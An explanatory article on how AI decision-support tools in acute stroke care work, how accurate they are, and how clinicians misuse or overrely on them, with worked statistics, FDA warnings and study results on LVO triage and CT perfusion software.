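# Inappropriate use of AI decision-support tools in stroke care, and how to reduce overreliance

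## What do AI tools do in stroke care, and when is their use inappropriate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for stroke analyse a patient's brain scans and records to produce an alert, a measurement, a prediction or a suggested treatment. Doctors still make the treatment decisions, so the good or harm a tool does depends on both its accuracy and how people use its output. Clinicians may trust a wrong output, use a tool for patients or questions it has not been tested on, or draw a conclusion that a correct output does not support. They may also ignore a correct output.

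### Stroke and its treatment

A stroke is sudden damage to part of the brain from a blocked or burst blood vessel. In an ischaemic stroke, a clot usually blocks an artery, and the brain tissue it supplies begins to die. In a haemorrhagic stroke, a vessel bursts and blood leaks into or around the brain. Ischaemic strokes account for about 65% of strokes worldwide, or about 7.8 million new cases a year, according to the 2026 review *Ischemic Stroke and Traumatic Brain Injury*.

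An ischaemic stroke, caused by a blocked artery, and a bleed in the brain can look identical at the bedside, with a drooping face, a weak arm and lost speech, but they need very different treatment. Thrombolysis, which uses a drug to dissolve the clot, can restore blood flow in an ischaemic stroke but would make a bleed worse, so the patient has a brain scan first. Thrombectomy removes the clot through a catheter and is used for large vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage of one of the brain's large arteries.

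Thrombolysis and thrombectomy both work better the sooner they start. A patient loses nearly 1.9 million neurons for every minute without treatment, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care* (Heeralal, Chadee and colleagues, 2025). NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that each 20-minute delay to thrombectomy cuts the chance of full recovery by around 1%. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of its new guideline, endorses thrombolysis within 4.5 hours for patients with disabling symptoms, and up to 9 hours for some whom advanced imaging shows to be suitable. It also extends thrombectomy to some patients with larger areas of dead tissue, whom doctors previously considered ineligible.

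Two scales recur in the research. The National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS) is a 15-item bedside examination that measures how severe the stroke is now, with higher scores for worse deficits. The modified Rankin Scale (mRS) measures how disabled the person is afterwards, usually at three months, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead); researchers commonly count 0 to 2 as independence. The mRS is crude. A patient who dies of an unrelated cause still receives the worst score, so a model trained on these scores also learns from deaths that the stroke did not cause, as Nicholson (2026) reports from a neurology congress in *Advancing AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Acute Stroke*.

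### One patient, several tools

In a hypothetical case, a 72-year-old woman suddenly cannot speak or lift her right arm. An ambulance brings her to a local hospital that can give thrombolysis but cannot perform thrombectomy. A doctor scores her at 16 on the NIHSS and sends her for a plain CT scan, then a CT angiogram, in which injected dye makes the arteries visible.

Triage software moves suspicious scans up the queue and alerts the team, but it does not diagnose. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez et al., 2023) describes how this worked at the hospitals in its trial. The scanner automatically sent each angiogram to a cloud server, where an algorithm classified it as showing a large vessel occlusion or not. The team received the result as a phone notification, on average less than five minutes after the scan. The same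 app included an image viewer so recipients could check the arteries themselves.

Measurement software uses a plain CT to calculate the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS), a 10-point measure of early injury in the territory of the middle cerebral artery. From a CT perfusion scan, which tracks blood flow through the tissue, it estimates the volume of the core, where tissue is probably beyond rescue, and of the surrounding penumbra, which treatment might still save. These estimates depend on the patient lying still. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* (Urfy and Mir, 2026) reviews research in which movement made 13% of the automated maps from RAPID, a leading product, unreliable.

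The team must now decide whether to give thrombolysis. Guideline-based recommendation software applies published rules to facts such as the time since onset, the severity of the deficit and the scan findings, and returns the treatment the rules prescribe. Its advice can be no better than the rules or the facts staff enter. A program still using the previous American guideline would exclude some patients with larger cores who are eligible under the new one. Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) warn in *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* that their recommendations suit most but not all circumstances and should not replace clinical judgement.

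Her husband will want to know whether she will recover. An outcome-prediction tool estimates her mRS at three months from her age, her NIHSS score, her scans and similar data. In research that Nicholson reports, experienced stroke neurologists predicted the three-month score with about 60% accuracy from clinical information alone, and neural networks did about as well. With MRI scans added, both improved, and the networks became more accurate than the neurologists. Such tools are hardly used on wards yet. Urfy and Mir found no dedicated outcome-prediction tool for stroke with regulatory clearance or wide adoption.

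Someone on the team could also type the case into a large language model, the kind of system behind general-purpose chatbots, and ask what to do. Urfy and Mir, whose search ran to December 2025, found no prospective trial of such a model in stroke decisions and no such model that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for stroke. They cite one experiment in which GPT-4o, under a tightly structured prompt, followed the thrombolysis guideline every time. They doubt that the result would hold in a real emergency department, because small changes in wording can change a model's recommendation. This kind of use is hard to count because it doesn't require a hospital to buy anything.

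The angiogram does show an LVO, so she needs a transfer. Only 17 of England's 24 specialist centres offer thrombectomy 24 hours a day, as Rowe reported in *Thousands of stroke patients denied life-changing treatment, charity warns* (2026). An early alert lets the receiving team look at the images and start preparing while the ambulance is on its way.

### How common the tools are in 2026

Officially, all 107 stroke centres in England use AI tools (Digital Health, *All 107 stroke centres in England using AI technology, says NHSE*, 2024). NHS England says the rollout was completed in summer 2024.

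Estimates of AI use in American stroke care depend on what researchers count. *Assessing Real-world Artificial Intelligence Use Among United States Stroke Centers*, by Buonafede, Adu-Kyei and colleagues, reports an interim analysis of a survey in which 119 of 141 hospitals that treat stroke (84%) used AI. Medicare claims give a much lower figure. In a study described in AuntMinnie's *Hospital resources tied to AI adoption for stroke detection*, billed use peaked in 2022 at 21% of inpatient stroke episodes requiring thrombolysis. The claims study counted only episodes in which a hospital billed under a particular code, while the survey counted any centre that used the software. Both found the tools concentrated in larger, specialised centres. The claims data stop in 2023 and neither study measures use in 2026, though Urfy and Mir write that the tools are deployed in thousands of hospitals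 worldwide.

Most of these products read images. Of 214 medical-imaging AI applications with regulatory approval, 73 are for the brain and nervous system, and more than half of those are for stroke, according to *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a validation study from May 2026.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. A developer can usually raise one, while lowering the other, by changing how suspicious a scan must look before the software sends an alert.

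Two commercial products show the trade-off between missed blockages and false alarms. In a single-centre American study included in the meta-analysis *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* (2026), RAPID-LVO had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 86%, while CINA-LVO had 76% and 98%. If 1,000 people with suspected stroke were scanned and 100 of them had an LVO, at these rates RAPID-LVO would miss 10 blockages and raise 126 false alarms, while CINA-LVO would miss 24 and raise 18.

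A doctor who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is that the patient has a blockage. This probability is the positive predictive value. In the example, 90 of RAPID-LVO's 216 alerts would be right (42%), compared with 76 of CINA-LVO's 94 (81%). The negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who truly have no blockage. Both values depend on how common the condition is. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had an LVO, 73% of RAPID-LVO's alerts would be right with the same software, though it would miss 30 blockages instead of 10. Predictive values from one hospital may therefore not hold at another, a concern that *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (2026) also raises about routine practice.

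Prediction models need two further measures. The first is discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly by risk. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Urfy and Mir cite a 2022 meta-analysis that found an AUROC of 0.81 for models predicting outcome after thrombectomy, with no general advantage over existing clinical scores.

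A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among 100 patients given a 30% chance of independence, about 30 should become independent. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a well-calibrated model's probabilities were all halved, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would stay the same, but families would be told half the correct chance of independence.

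### Three ways to use a tool inappropriately

Every product has an intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which the manufacturer designed it and the regulator cleared it. The Methinks Stroke Suite, an LVO detector that the cohort study *CATalyze-AI* (2026) put into practice, is typical. It is a triage and notification system, not a diagnostic test, and clinicians are to use its results "in conjunction with other patient information and based on professional judgement" when they prioritise images.

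A separate limit is the tool's validated scope, meaning the patients, scans, settings and questions on which somebody has tested its performance. For example, software finds clots less reliably in the second segment of the middle cerebral artery (M2), which is smaller than the trunk it branches from. *Use of artificial intelligence in the management of stroke*, a 2025 scoping review, reports a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 97% for M2 blockages. An alert is therefore informative, but the absence of one is weak reassurance because the software misses about a third of these blockages. Brand names make these limits harder to see because one company may sell separate modules for bleeding, LVO, ASPECTS and perfusion, as the product table in *Role of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) shows. Good results for one module are not evidence that another performs well.

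Inappropriate use takes three forms. The first is trusting a wrong output, as when the software sends no alert and the doctor admits the patient to a general ward without opening an angiogram that plainly shows the blockage. The second is using the tool outside its scope, as when a team rules out an M2 blockage because software tested mainly on larger arteries found nothing. The third is treating a triage alert as a diagnosis, which the FDA warned about in 2022.

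A clinician can also draw a conclusion that the output does not support. For example, a team might withhold thrombectomy because a model gives the patient a 10% chance of independence with the procedure, when her chance without it might be 3%. The difference between those two numbers is the treatment effect, and a model that predicts only the outcome does not estimate it. A more accurate model would not have prevented this mistake, because the 10% prediction may already be accurate.

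### Overreliance and underreliance

The vocabulary for these problems comes largely from aviation and industrial control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people relate to automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effects on the people still responsible for it. A hospital would commit abuse in this sense if it sent every alert to the on-call team's phones without giving anyone the time or screen needed to check the scans.

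Their "misuse" is narrower than inappropriate use in stroke care. It covers the doctor who never opened the angiogram, but it is a poorer fit for the team that misread the 10%, because that team's mistake was about what the number meant, not how much to trust it.

Overreliance produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when software reports a bleed that is not there and the team withholds thrombolysis. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, like the blockage on the unopened angiogram. Heeralal and colleagues warn that a false report of a bleed can lead to lost treatment and that a missed LVO can delay thrombectomy. Both errors often stem from automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. Experiments have measured this bias in several branches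 of medicine.

Underreliance means rejecting or neglecting a correct and useful output. Parasuraman and Riley call this disuse and trace it commonly to false alarms, which multiply when designers set the alert threshold without considering how rare the condition is. The worked example above has this problem, with 126 false alerts to 90 true ones, so a tired registrar who has learned to dismiss the notification is responding to experience. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note that research has found both overreliance and underreliance among human operators. A remedy that only teaches distrust would therefore replace overreliance with underreliance.

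Correct outputs help clinicians. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography* (2025), 21 NHS clinicians read 20 stroke cases with and without software, at least two weeks apart. They detected large vessel occlusion more accurately and faster with the software. The test was small and artificial, since half the cases had a blockage, but it suggests that clinicians who disregard the software on principle lose some accuracy and speed.

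It is less certain how much patients lose when a doctor ignores a correct alert. In the trial by Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, the software cut the time from hospital arrival to the start of thrombectomy by 11.2 minutes. The odds ratio for independence at 90 days was 1.3, but the confidence interval, 0.42 to 4.0, was too wide to show whether patients recovered better, worse or the same. NHS England reports larger changes from an observational study. Thrombectomy rates rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at hospitals with the software and from 1.6% to 2.6% at other hospitals, so some of the gain would probably have happened anyway. The biggest improvements were at hospitals without their own neuroradiology expertise, and patients there probably lose the most when a doctor working at night ignores a correct alert.

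## What happens when a triage alert is treated as a diagnosis?

A team that treats the result of LVO triage software as a diagnosis may transfer a patient with no blockage to another hospital because of a false alert, or miss a treatable blockage because the software gave no alert. The second mistake is harder to notice and usually does more harm. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites pooled trial data in which each hour of delay before blood flow returned cut the share of patients who regained independence by 5.2 percentage points.

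### From the scanner to the phone

Once the CT angiogram is complete, the original goes to the radiologist's reading queue, as it would in a hospital with no AI, and a copy goes to the algorithm's server. The software traces the arteries, measures features consistent with a blocked large vessel, and compares the result with a fixed threshold. It sends a phone alert with an image preview only if the result is above that threshold.

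Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO*, a summary of one product's FDA clearance, gives notification times of 86 to 178 seconds. In the Houston trial from the first section, the alert often arrived before doctors could open the angiogram on the hospital's own viewing system.

The phone preview also has limits. Viz.ai, which makes the LVO software used in that trial, has a sister product for bleeds around the brain. That product's *Indications for Use* page warns that preview images may be compressed and are for information only. Clinicians must open the uncompressed images on a diagnostic viewer before making decisions about care.

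The radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not. This rule makes an imperfect algorithm acceptable. If the algorithm misses a blockage, the patient is in roughly the same position as she would be without the software, because a radiologist will still read her scan, though she may wait slightly longer behind flagged scans. But if the stroke team has already stood down because no alert came, the radiologist's report may arrive after the ambulance crew has left and the best hours for treatment have passed.

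When the software sends no alert, it may have examined the arteries and scored them below the threshold. But the blockage may also be in an artery the product does not assess, the analysis may have failed, or the images may never have reached the server. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) reports that Aidoc's software gave no valid output for 227 of 3,031 emergency angiograms (7.5%) from ten hospitals. *CATalyze-AI*, a Spanish study, found five transferred patients whose images had never reached the software.

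### The FDA's warning

The US FDA's April 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, reported that information from real-world use suggested some providers might not know what the software was for. The agency warned that using it for diagnosis could lead to a wrong diagnosis and so to injury or death.

The letter made five recommendations. Clinicians should never let the software replace an imaging physician's reading, and they should remember that an unflagged scan may still show an LVO. They should understand that using the software to set priorities can improve workflow, but does not remove any scan from the reading queue. They should also check the label or ask the manufacturer which arteries their product was designed and tested to assess.

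The agency published no count of incidents, hospitals or injured patients, and it did not describe the information that prompted the letter. It was worried enough to write to the whole profession, but hospitals cannot tell from the letter how often the mistake happens.

In July 2023 the FDA left its recommendations unchanged and added one study to the page, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which had appeared online that May. The FDA funded the study, and researchers from the agency and the American College of Radiology contributed to it (American College of Radiology, 2023). The researchers tested two cleared products on data from two American medical centres. In the internal carotid artery and the first segment of the middle cerebral artery (M1), sensitivity was similar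 to what the manufacturers had reported, but it was lower in the M2 segment and the other smaller branches. In quite a few cases the algorithm could not interpret the images. The software has changed since then, so these findings are now mainly of historical interest, though newer studies show the same drop in smaller arteries.

The College was also concerned that a treating doctor may act on the result before any radiologist has checked the scan, because the manufacturer's own app sends it to a phone in near real time with little or no warning that it is for triage only. Radiologists have a professional interest in keeping their reading at the centre of care. The College describes early action on the result as a potential risk and does not say how many patients it has affected.

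Checking the images on a phone is a poor substitute for a proper reading. Neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal explained in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* that small blood vessel branches pass in and out of successive slices, so the reader has to scroll back and forth to follow each one. That is hard on a smartphone in a brightly lit room. He thought any overreliance would come from conscientious teams trying to do meticulous work in very little time. He finds the alerts very helpful for deciding which scan to open next when he has 40 urgent ones on his list.

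Adverse event reports in MAUDE, a public FDA database, may show how often things go wrong. American manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and clinicians may report others voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 cleared devices. The vast majority concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, leaving few for all the other devices combined, including stroke software.

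A small number of reports is weak evidence of safety. Someone has to connect an injury with the software before reporting it, and when a doctor overlooks a blockage after receiving no alert, it will often look like the doctor's mistake alone. Searches can also miss reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* retrieved reports up to August 2024 by manufacturer and device name, so its count could not include a report that named neither.

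### Why an unflagged scan is not an all-clear

Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 people with suspected stroke, 200 of them have an LVO, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Zhou and colleagues use the same 20% share of LVOs as their main illustration for emergency triage.

| | LVO present | No LVO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| No alert | 20 | 720 | 740 |

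Of the 740 unflagged scans, 720 are truly clear. That is 97.3%, and a tired doctor who hears the figure might reasonably stop looking.

But the 97.3% is high in large part because 80% of these patients had no LVO. Software that never sent an alert would be right about 80% of its unflagged scans, yet it would detect no LVOs. For the 200 patients who do have an LVO, the miss rate matters more, and 20 of them, or one in ten, get no alert.

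The 97.3% is also an average over everyone the hospital scanned, including people with mild or doubtful symptoms. The woman in the first section had severe symptoms. Suppose 60% of patients with symptoms like hers have an LVO. Of 1,000 such patients, 600 would have a blockage, and the software would miss 60 of them. It would correctly leave 360 of the other 400 unflagged. So 60 of the 420 patients without an alert, or one in seven, would have a blocked artery, which is too high a risk to send her to a general ward.

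These rates are close to published ones. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* pooled 11 studies with 10,937 patients and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. In the hospital with 200 blockages, that would mean 26 missed blockages and 40 false alarms. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 76% to 93%, which corresponds to 48 missed blockages at the low end and 14 at the high end.

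Products that look for an LVO on the plain CT, before dye is injected, miss more. Zhou and colleagues estimate a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 88%, which would mean 44 missed blockages in the same 1,000 patients. Expert readers had a lower sensitivity on these scans, 62%, so the software may still help a hospital that cannot perform an angiogram at once. All ten studies in the review were retrospective, and Zhou and colleagues rate the comparison with human readers as low-certainty evidence. They propose using the software as a prompt to arrange an angiogram or call a specialist, not as a substitute for the angiogram.

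Alerts need checking too, since 80 of the 260 in the table are false. According to *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, a 2026 review, false alerts often come from patient movement, calcified clots or arteries that are narrowed but still open. A doctor can look for all of these in the full images.

Andersson and colleagues found that radiologists catch blockages the software misses. Their 2024 scans contained 218 blockages of the kind the software was meant to find. The software found 178 and the routine radiology reports found 177, so neither was clearly better, but they missed different patients. The software found blockages in 42 scans where the radiologists had missed them, and the reports identified most or all of the 40 that the software missed. A hospital that relied on either one alone would have missed nearly a fifth of the blockages.

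The true losses were probably larger, because the researchers re-read a scan only if the software or the report had marked it positive or doubtful. A scan with a blockage that both missed would be counted as clear.

### Which arteries the software covers

The internal carotid artery carries blood up the neck to the middle cerebral artery, which has a main trunk (M1) and smaller branches (M2). The vertebral and basilar arteries supply the back of the brain. Doctors call a blockage in a smaller artery, such as an M2 branch, a medium vessel occlusion.

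Viz LVO is cleared to identify suspected blockages in only two places, the end of the internal carotid artery and the M1 segment of the middle cerebral artery, according to a summary by Innolitics (2022). Brainomix 360 Triage LVO has the same limit. Neither product's label covers a clot in the M2 segment or the basilar artery.

Many patients who receive treatment have clots outside those two segments. All 243 patients in the Houston trial underwent thrombectomy, and 70 of them (29%) had such clots, 51 in M2 and 19 in the arteries at the back of the brain. These patients would be the most likely to go untreated if a team using a two-segment product took the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

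Coverage can vary greatly between products. Researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch ran two of them, Aidoc's and Viz.ai's, on 1,557 consecutive angiograms from the summer of 2024. Aidoc (2026) publicized the results in a press release that doesn't name Viz.ai as the competitor. For medium vessel occlusions, Aidoc's product had a sensitivity of 92.3% and Viz.ai's 17.3%. Most of that gap arises because Aidoc's product is cleared for more arteries, but a missed clot is just as serious for the patient whether or not the software was cleared to detect it.

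The labels do not explain the other gap, which is in the large arteries that both products cover. Aidoc's software found 25 of the 27 blockages there (92.6%) and Viz.ai's found 19 (70.4%), a difference of only six patients.

| Product | Source | Sensitivity in large arteries | Sensitivity in smaller arteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viz LVO | *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023) | 100% (end of carotid), 93% (M1) | 49% (M2) |
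| Viz.ai | Texas comparison, in Aidoc | 70% | 17% |
| Aidoc | Texas comparison, in Aidoc | 93% | 92% |
| Aidoc | Andersson and colleagues | 93% | 76% |

The table shows that the same product can perform very differently in different studies. Aidoc's software found 92% of medium vessel occlusions in Texas but 76% in the larger ten-hospital study. Viz.ai's found nearly every large vessel occlusion in the 2023 prospective study but about 70% in Texas. Case mix, software version and how researchers decide which scans truly show a blockage could all contribute.

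Companies also choose which comparisons to publicise. NeurologyLive's *RapidAI Outperforms VizAI in Detecting Large Vessel Occlusion* reported that in DUEL, a study at a hospital in San Jose, RapidAI's software found 98% of large vessel occlusions and Viz LVO found 74%. RapidAI's blog post *DUEL Study published in AJNR* promotes the result and puts the sample at more than 1,500 consecutive stroke alerts. Yet the two products that did best in these comparisons, Aidoc and RapidAI, did much less well when tested against each other in 50 patients. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a scoping review, reports that Aidoc found 78% of large vessel occlusions in that comparison and RapidAI found 74%. The sample is too small to overturn the larger studies, but the result is a reason to distrust any single percentage in a sales presentation.

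Aidoc's release also misuses a statistic in a way that encourages the mistake the FDA warned about. It cites a negative predictive value of 99.3% as grounds for "high confidence in the notifications", but that value applies only to scans without a notification. The positive predictive value, which applies to scans with a notification, was 77%.

When few patients have a blockage, software can miss most blockages and still have a high negative predictive value. In the Texas results, Viz.ai's software missed nearly two-thirds of the blockages in large and medium arteries combined, yet its negative predictive value was 94.5%. Only about 8% of the patients had a blockage, so software that never sent an alert would have had a negative predictive value of about 92%.

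Aziz, Sriwastwa and colleagues, in *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, describe a surprising lack of information about how proprietary software for detecting blocked vessels works, who uses it and how it performs in unbiased real-world settings, so a doctor on call cannot easily find any of this out. In an earlier study of one algorithm, *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues (2024) found high accuracy for large arteries at the front of the brain and lower accuracy for medium vessels and the back of the brain. They argued that stroke teams need to know this difference.

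### What triage software achieves when teams use it as intended

The best evidence of benefit comes from the Houston trial, *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. Four hospitals switched on the alerts one at a time between January 2021 and February 2022. The order was random, except that the academic centre went last because it had many trainees to prepare.

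The staggered start matters because stroke centres are always trying to treat people faster, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other improvements made in the same years. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is open to this objection. It compared 84 thrombectomy patients treated before Viz LVO was introduced with 138 treated afterwards, over four years. One of its authors also works for Viz.ai. In Houston, treatment times showed no downward trend in the months before activation or in the months after it, which makes the alerts a more convincing cause of the drop between the two periods.

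Nearly all of the 11 minutes saved before thrombectomy came after the CT scan had begun, when an early alert should help. The time to thrombolysis did not clearly change.

Along with the algorithm, though, the hospitals introduced an image viewer and a group messaging system, so that specialists, anaesthetists and transport staff could prepare at the same time instead of one after another. The researchers suggest that people may also have worked faster because colleagues could see the clock. The trial does not show how much of the 11-minute improvement came from the AI.

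Deaths in the study fell from 31% to 13% after the software went live, but independence at 90 days did not clearly improve. The researchers have no firm explanation for the drop in deaths and point to small differences between the two groups, such as fewer clots in the carotid artery. A difference of eleven minutes could hardly account for such a large drop, so hospitals should not count on this benefit.

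The trial also provides little evidence about the danger the FDA described. It enrolled only people who underwent thrombectomy, so its results could not include a patient whose blockage both the software and clinicians missed.

*CATalyze-AI* tested the software in a setting where an alert might help more. Two hospitals in Catalonia that did not perform thrombectomy sent their plain CT scans to the software, and a stroke neurologist in Barcelona assessed the patients by video. If the software rated an LVO as highly probable and the neurologist thought thrombectomy might help, the protocol encouraged a transfer without waiting for an angiogram. The study compared 136 patients transferred under this protocol with 129 transferred before it was introduced.

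The decision to transfer came no sooner with the software, as the median time from arrival to the ambulance request was 59 minutes before its introduction and 61 minutes after, and the adjusted difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The neurologists also did not skip the angiogram. Its use at the two local hospitals rose from 28% to 81% of patients, probably because their radiology departments had become able to offer it more often. The time from arrival to thrombectomy fell by about 31 minutes, but the researchers link this mainly to the extra angiograms, which spared patients a second scan in Barcelona.

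The neurologists seem to have preferred to act on clinical signs and images they could see for themselves. The plain-CT result was only a "high" or "low" probability, which they could not immediately verify. With an angiogram, a doctor can check the artery in question. The finding may not apply to hospitals where no stroke specialist is available, which have the most to gain from the software but are the least able to check it.

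Of the 69 people whose plain CT the software rated as low probability, 20 went on to have a thrombectomy. If the neurologists had treated the low rating as a diagnosis, those 20 patients might have stayed in a hospital that could not remove their clots. The share would be lower among all patients with a low rating, because the study included only people whom a neurologist had already chosen to transfer.

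## What goes wrong when the patient, the scan or the question is outside the validated scope?

A tool used outside its validated scope usually still gives an answer, and that answer looks just like a reliable one. CT perfusion software can report no dead tissue in a patient who moved during the scan. A limit on core size from older trials can rule out treatment for a patient even though newer trials suggest treating them. A chatbot will advise on thrombolysis even if nobody has tested it on similar patients. A clinician can check a large vessel occlusion alert against the angiogram, but an estimate of core volume or a chatbot's advice is much harder to check.

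### How CT perfusion software turns blood flow into volumes

For a CT perfusion scan, staff inject dye into a vein, and the scanner images the same part of the brain about every 1.5 seconds for 45 seconds or more. Each small cube of tissue brightens as the dye arrives and fades as it drains. Beyond a blocked artery, the dye arrives late and drains slowly.

The brightness curve also depends on how the dye reached the brain, so the software measures a second curve in a healthy artery. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Quantification of Affected Brain Volume from Computed Tomography Perfusion*, set out how the two are related:

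tissue(t) = CBF × ∫₀ᵗ artery(u) · R(t − u) du

CBF is cerebral blood flow. R is the residue function, the fraction of dye that would remain in the tissue after a given time if it had all arrived at once. The software works backwards from the two measured curves to find CBF and R, a step called deconvolution. The resulting curve peaks at a time called Tmax, which indicates how late blood reaches that piece of tissue.

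CT does not measure absolute blood flow well, so the software compares each region with its mirror image on the other side of the brain. RAPID counts tissue as core if its flow is below 30% of the flow on the other side, and as critically short of blood if Tmax exceeds six seconds. The penumbra is the second volume minus the first. *RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke* (Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a core of 57 mL and a total underperfused area of 224 mL. That left 167 mL of tissue to save, and a mismatch ratio (224 divided by 57) of 3.9.

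Doctors use these numbers to choose patients for late treatment. A common definition of a favourable scan, or "target mismatch", requires a ratio of at least 1.8, an underperfused region of at least 15 mL and a core under 70 mL.

The core in this calculation is tissue predicted to die because it receives so little blood, not tissue in which dead cells have been detected. According to Zedde, Merlino and colleagues (2026), in *Computed Tomography Perfusion in Suspected Ischemic Stroke*, researchers derived most of the thresholds from patients with an LVO whose arteries doctors reopened early and completely. A doctor reading the scan does not yet know whether the patient's artery will be reopened as early or as completely.

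### Movement, poor contrast and old damage

Sometimes the software produces no result. Suomalainen, Martinez-Majander and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of core and perfusion lesion volumes*, report that 51 of 1,657 patients (3%) at Helsinki University Hospital had no RAPID maps because they had moved too much or the dye had arrived poorly. A smaller study, *Comparison of time consumption and success rate*, found that 15 of 135 perfusion scans failed (11%), compared with 3 of 302 CT angiograms (1%). Severe movement caused 12 of the 15 perfusion failures. The patients whose perfusion scans failed had more severe strokes, with a median NIHSS score of 17, compared with 13 for the others.

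A wrong volume is more dangerous than a missing map, because the team can see that a map is missing and look elsewhere. Buoso and colleagues describe a 79-year-old man with paralysis of his right arm and leg who moved abruptly during the scan. RAPID calculated a core of 0 mL, although his plain CT already showed damaged tissue. When a patient moves, the same point in the image shows different parts of the brain over time, which distorts the curves the software needs for deconvolution.

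Contrast timing can also distort the results. If the scan ends before the dye has drained, for example, the software has only part of each curve. RAPID can print a warning about this, but it doesn't catch every bad scan. Kim and colleagues examined 81 scans on which either RAPID or their own program had given a warning. A radiologist judged 60 unfit for use or usable only with caution, and RAPID had warned about 37 of those. Several of the researchers work for Neurophet, which is developing the rival program. Because the sample left out scans that both programs had passed, the study shows that RAPID misses some bad scans, but not how many.

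Software that looks only at blood flow may count an old stroke as new core, because scar tissue also has little flow. To prevent this, Olea, another perfusion product, also requires a Tmax above two seconds. Damage on the side opposite the new stroke makes the software underestimate the core, because that side is the standard for normal flow. If flow there is only half of normal, the 30% threshold falls to 15% of normal, and tissue receiving 20% no longer counts as core. A long-standing narrowed artery can also delay the dye's arrival in tissue that has adapted to the narrowing, and Zedde and colleagues warn that the software may then grossly overestimate the threatened area.

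Automated perfusion maps often miss small strokes and those at the back of the brain. In research that Zedde and colleagues review, the automated maps detected 56% of infarcts in the cortex, 25% of those at the back of the brain and only 6% of those deep beneath the cortex. Readers who examined all the perfusion maps themselves detected 42% of the deep infarcts. Buoso and colleagues describe a 70-year-old man with a fresh infarct in the cerebellum for whom RAPID reported 0 mL of core and 0 mL of threatened tissue. A result of 0 mL therefore doesn't justify sending a patient like him home.

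### Scanning very early, or after the artery has reopened

Blood flow at the moment of the scan shows how severe the shortage is, but not how long it has lasted. Brain tissue can survive a severe shortage for a short time, so if the scan comes soon after the stroke begins, the software may count living tissue as dead. Researchers call this error a ghost infarct core.

Busto, Morotti and colleagues (2025), in *CT-Perfusion Absolute Ghost Infarct Core Is a Rare Phenomenon*, looked for ghost cores in 652 patients in Florence whose arteries doctors had successfully reopened. In 106 of them (16%), the software's core was more than 10 mL larger than the infarct visible a day later. In 35 (about 5%), no infarct was visible, although the software had reported a median core of 26 mL. Nearly all of those 35 were scanned in the early treatment window, where the rate was 8%, compared with 1% in the late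 window.

Busto and colleagues conclude that ghost cores are too rare to make perfusion scans much less reliable for choosing patients. But their study included only people whom doctors had already selected for thrombectomy, so anyone refused because of a ghost core would not be in the data. The hospital also used Olea with a threshold of 40%, which counts more tissue as core than RAPID's 30%, so the rates may not apply to RAPID.

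The software can also make the reverse error and underestimate the core once an artery has begun to reopen. Blood returns to tissue that is already dead, so the software no longer counts that tissue as core. Busto, Scola and Fainardi (2023), in *Computed tomography perfusion ischemic core underestimation*, describe an 82-year-old man whose first plain CT showed a large area of damage. Three and a half hours later, after his artery had partly reopened, the software reported a core of 3.8 mL. A doctor who looked only at the perfusion result would have thought that almost all of his brain could still be saved.

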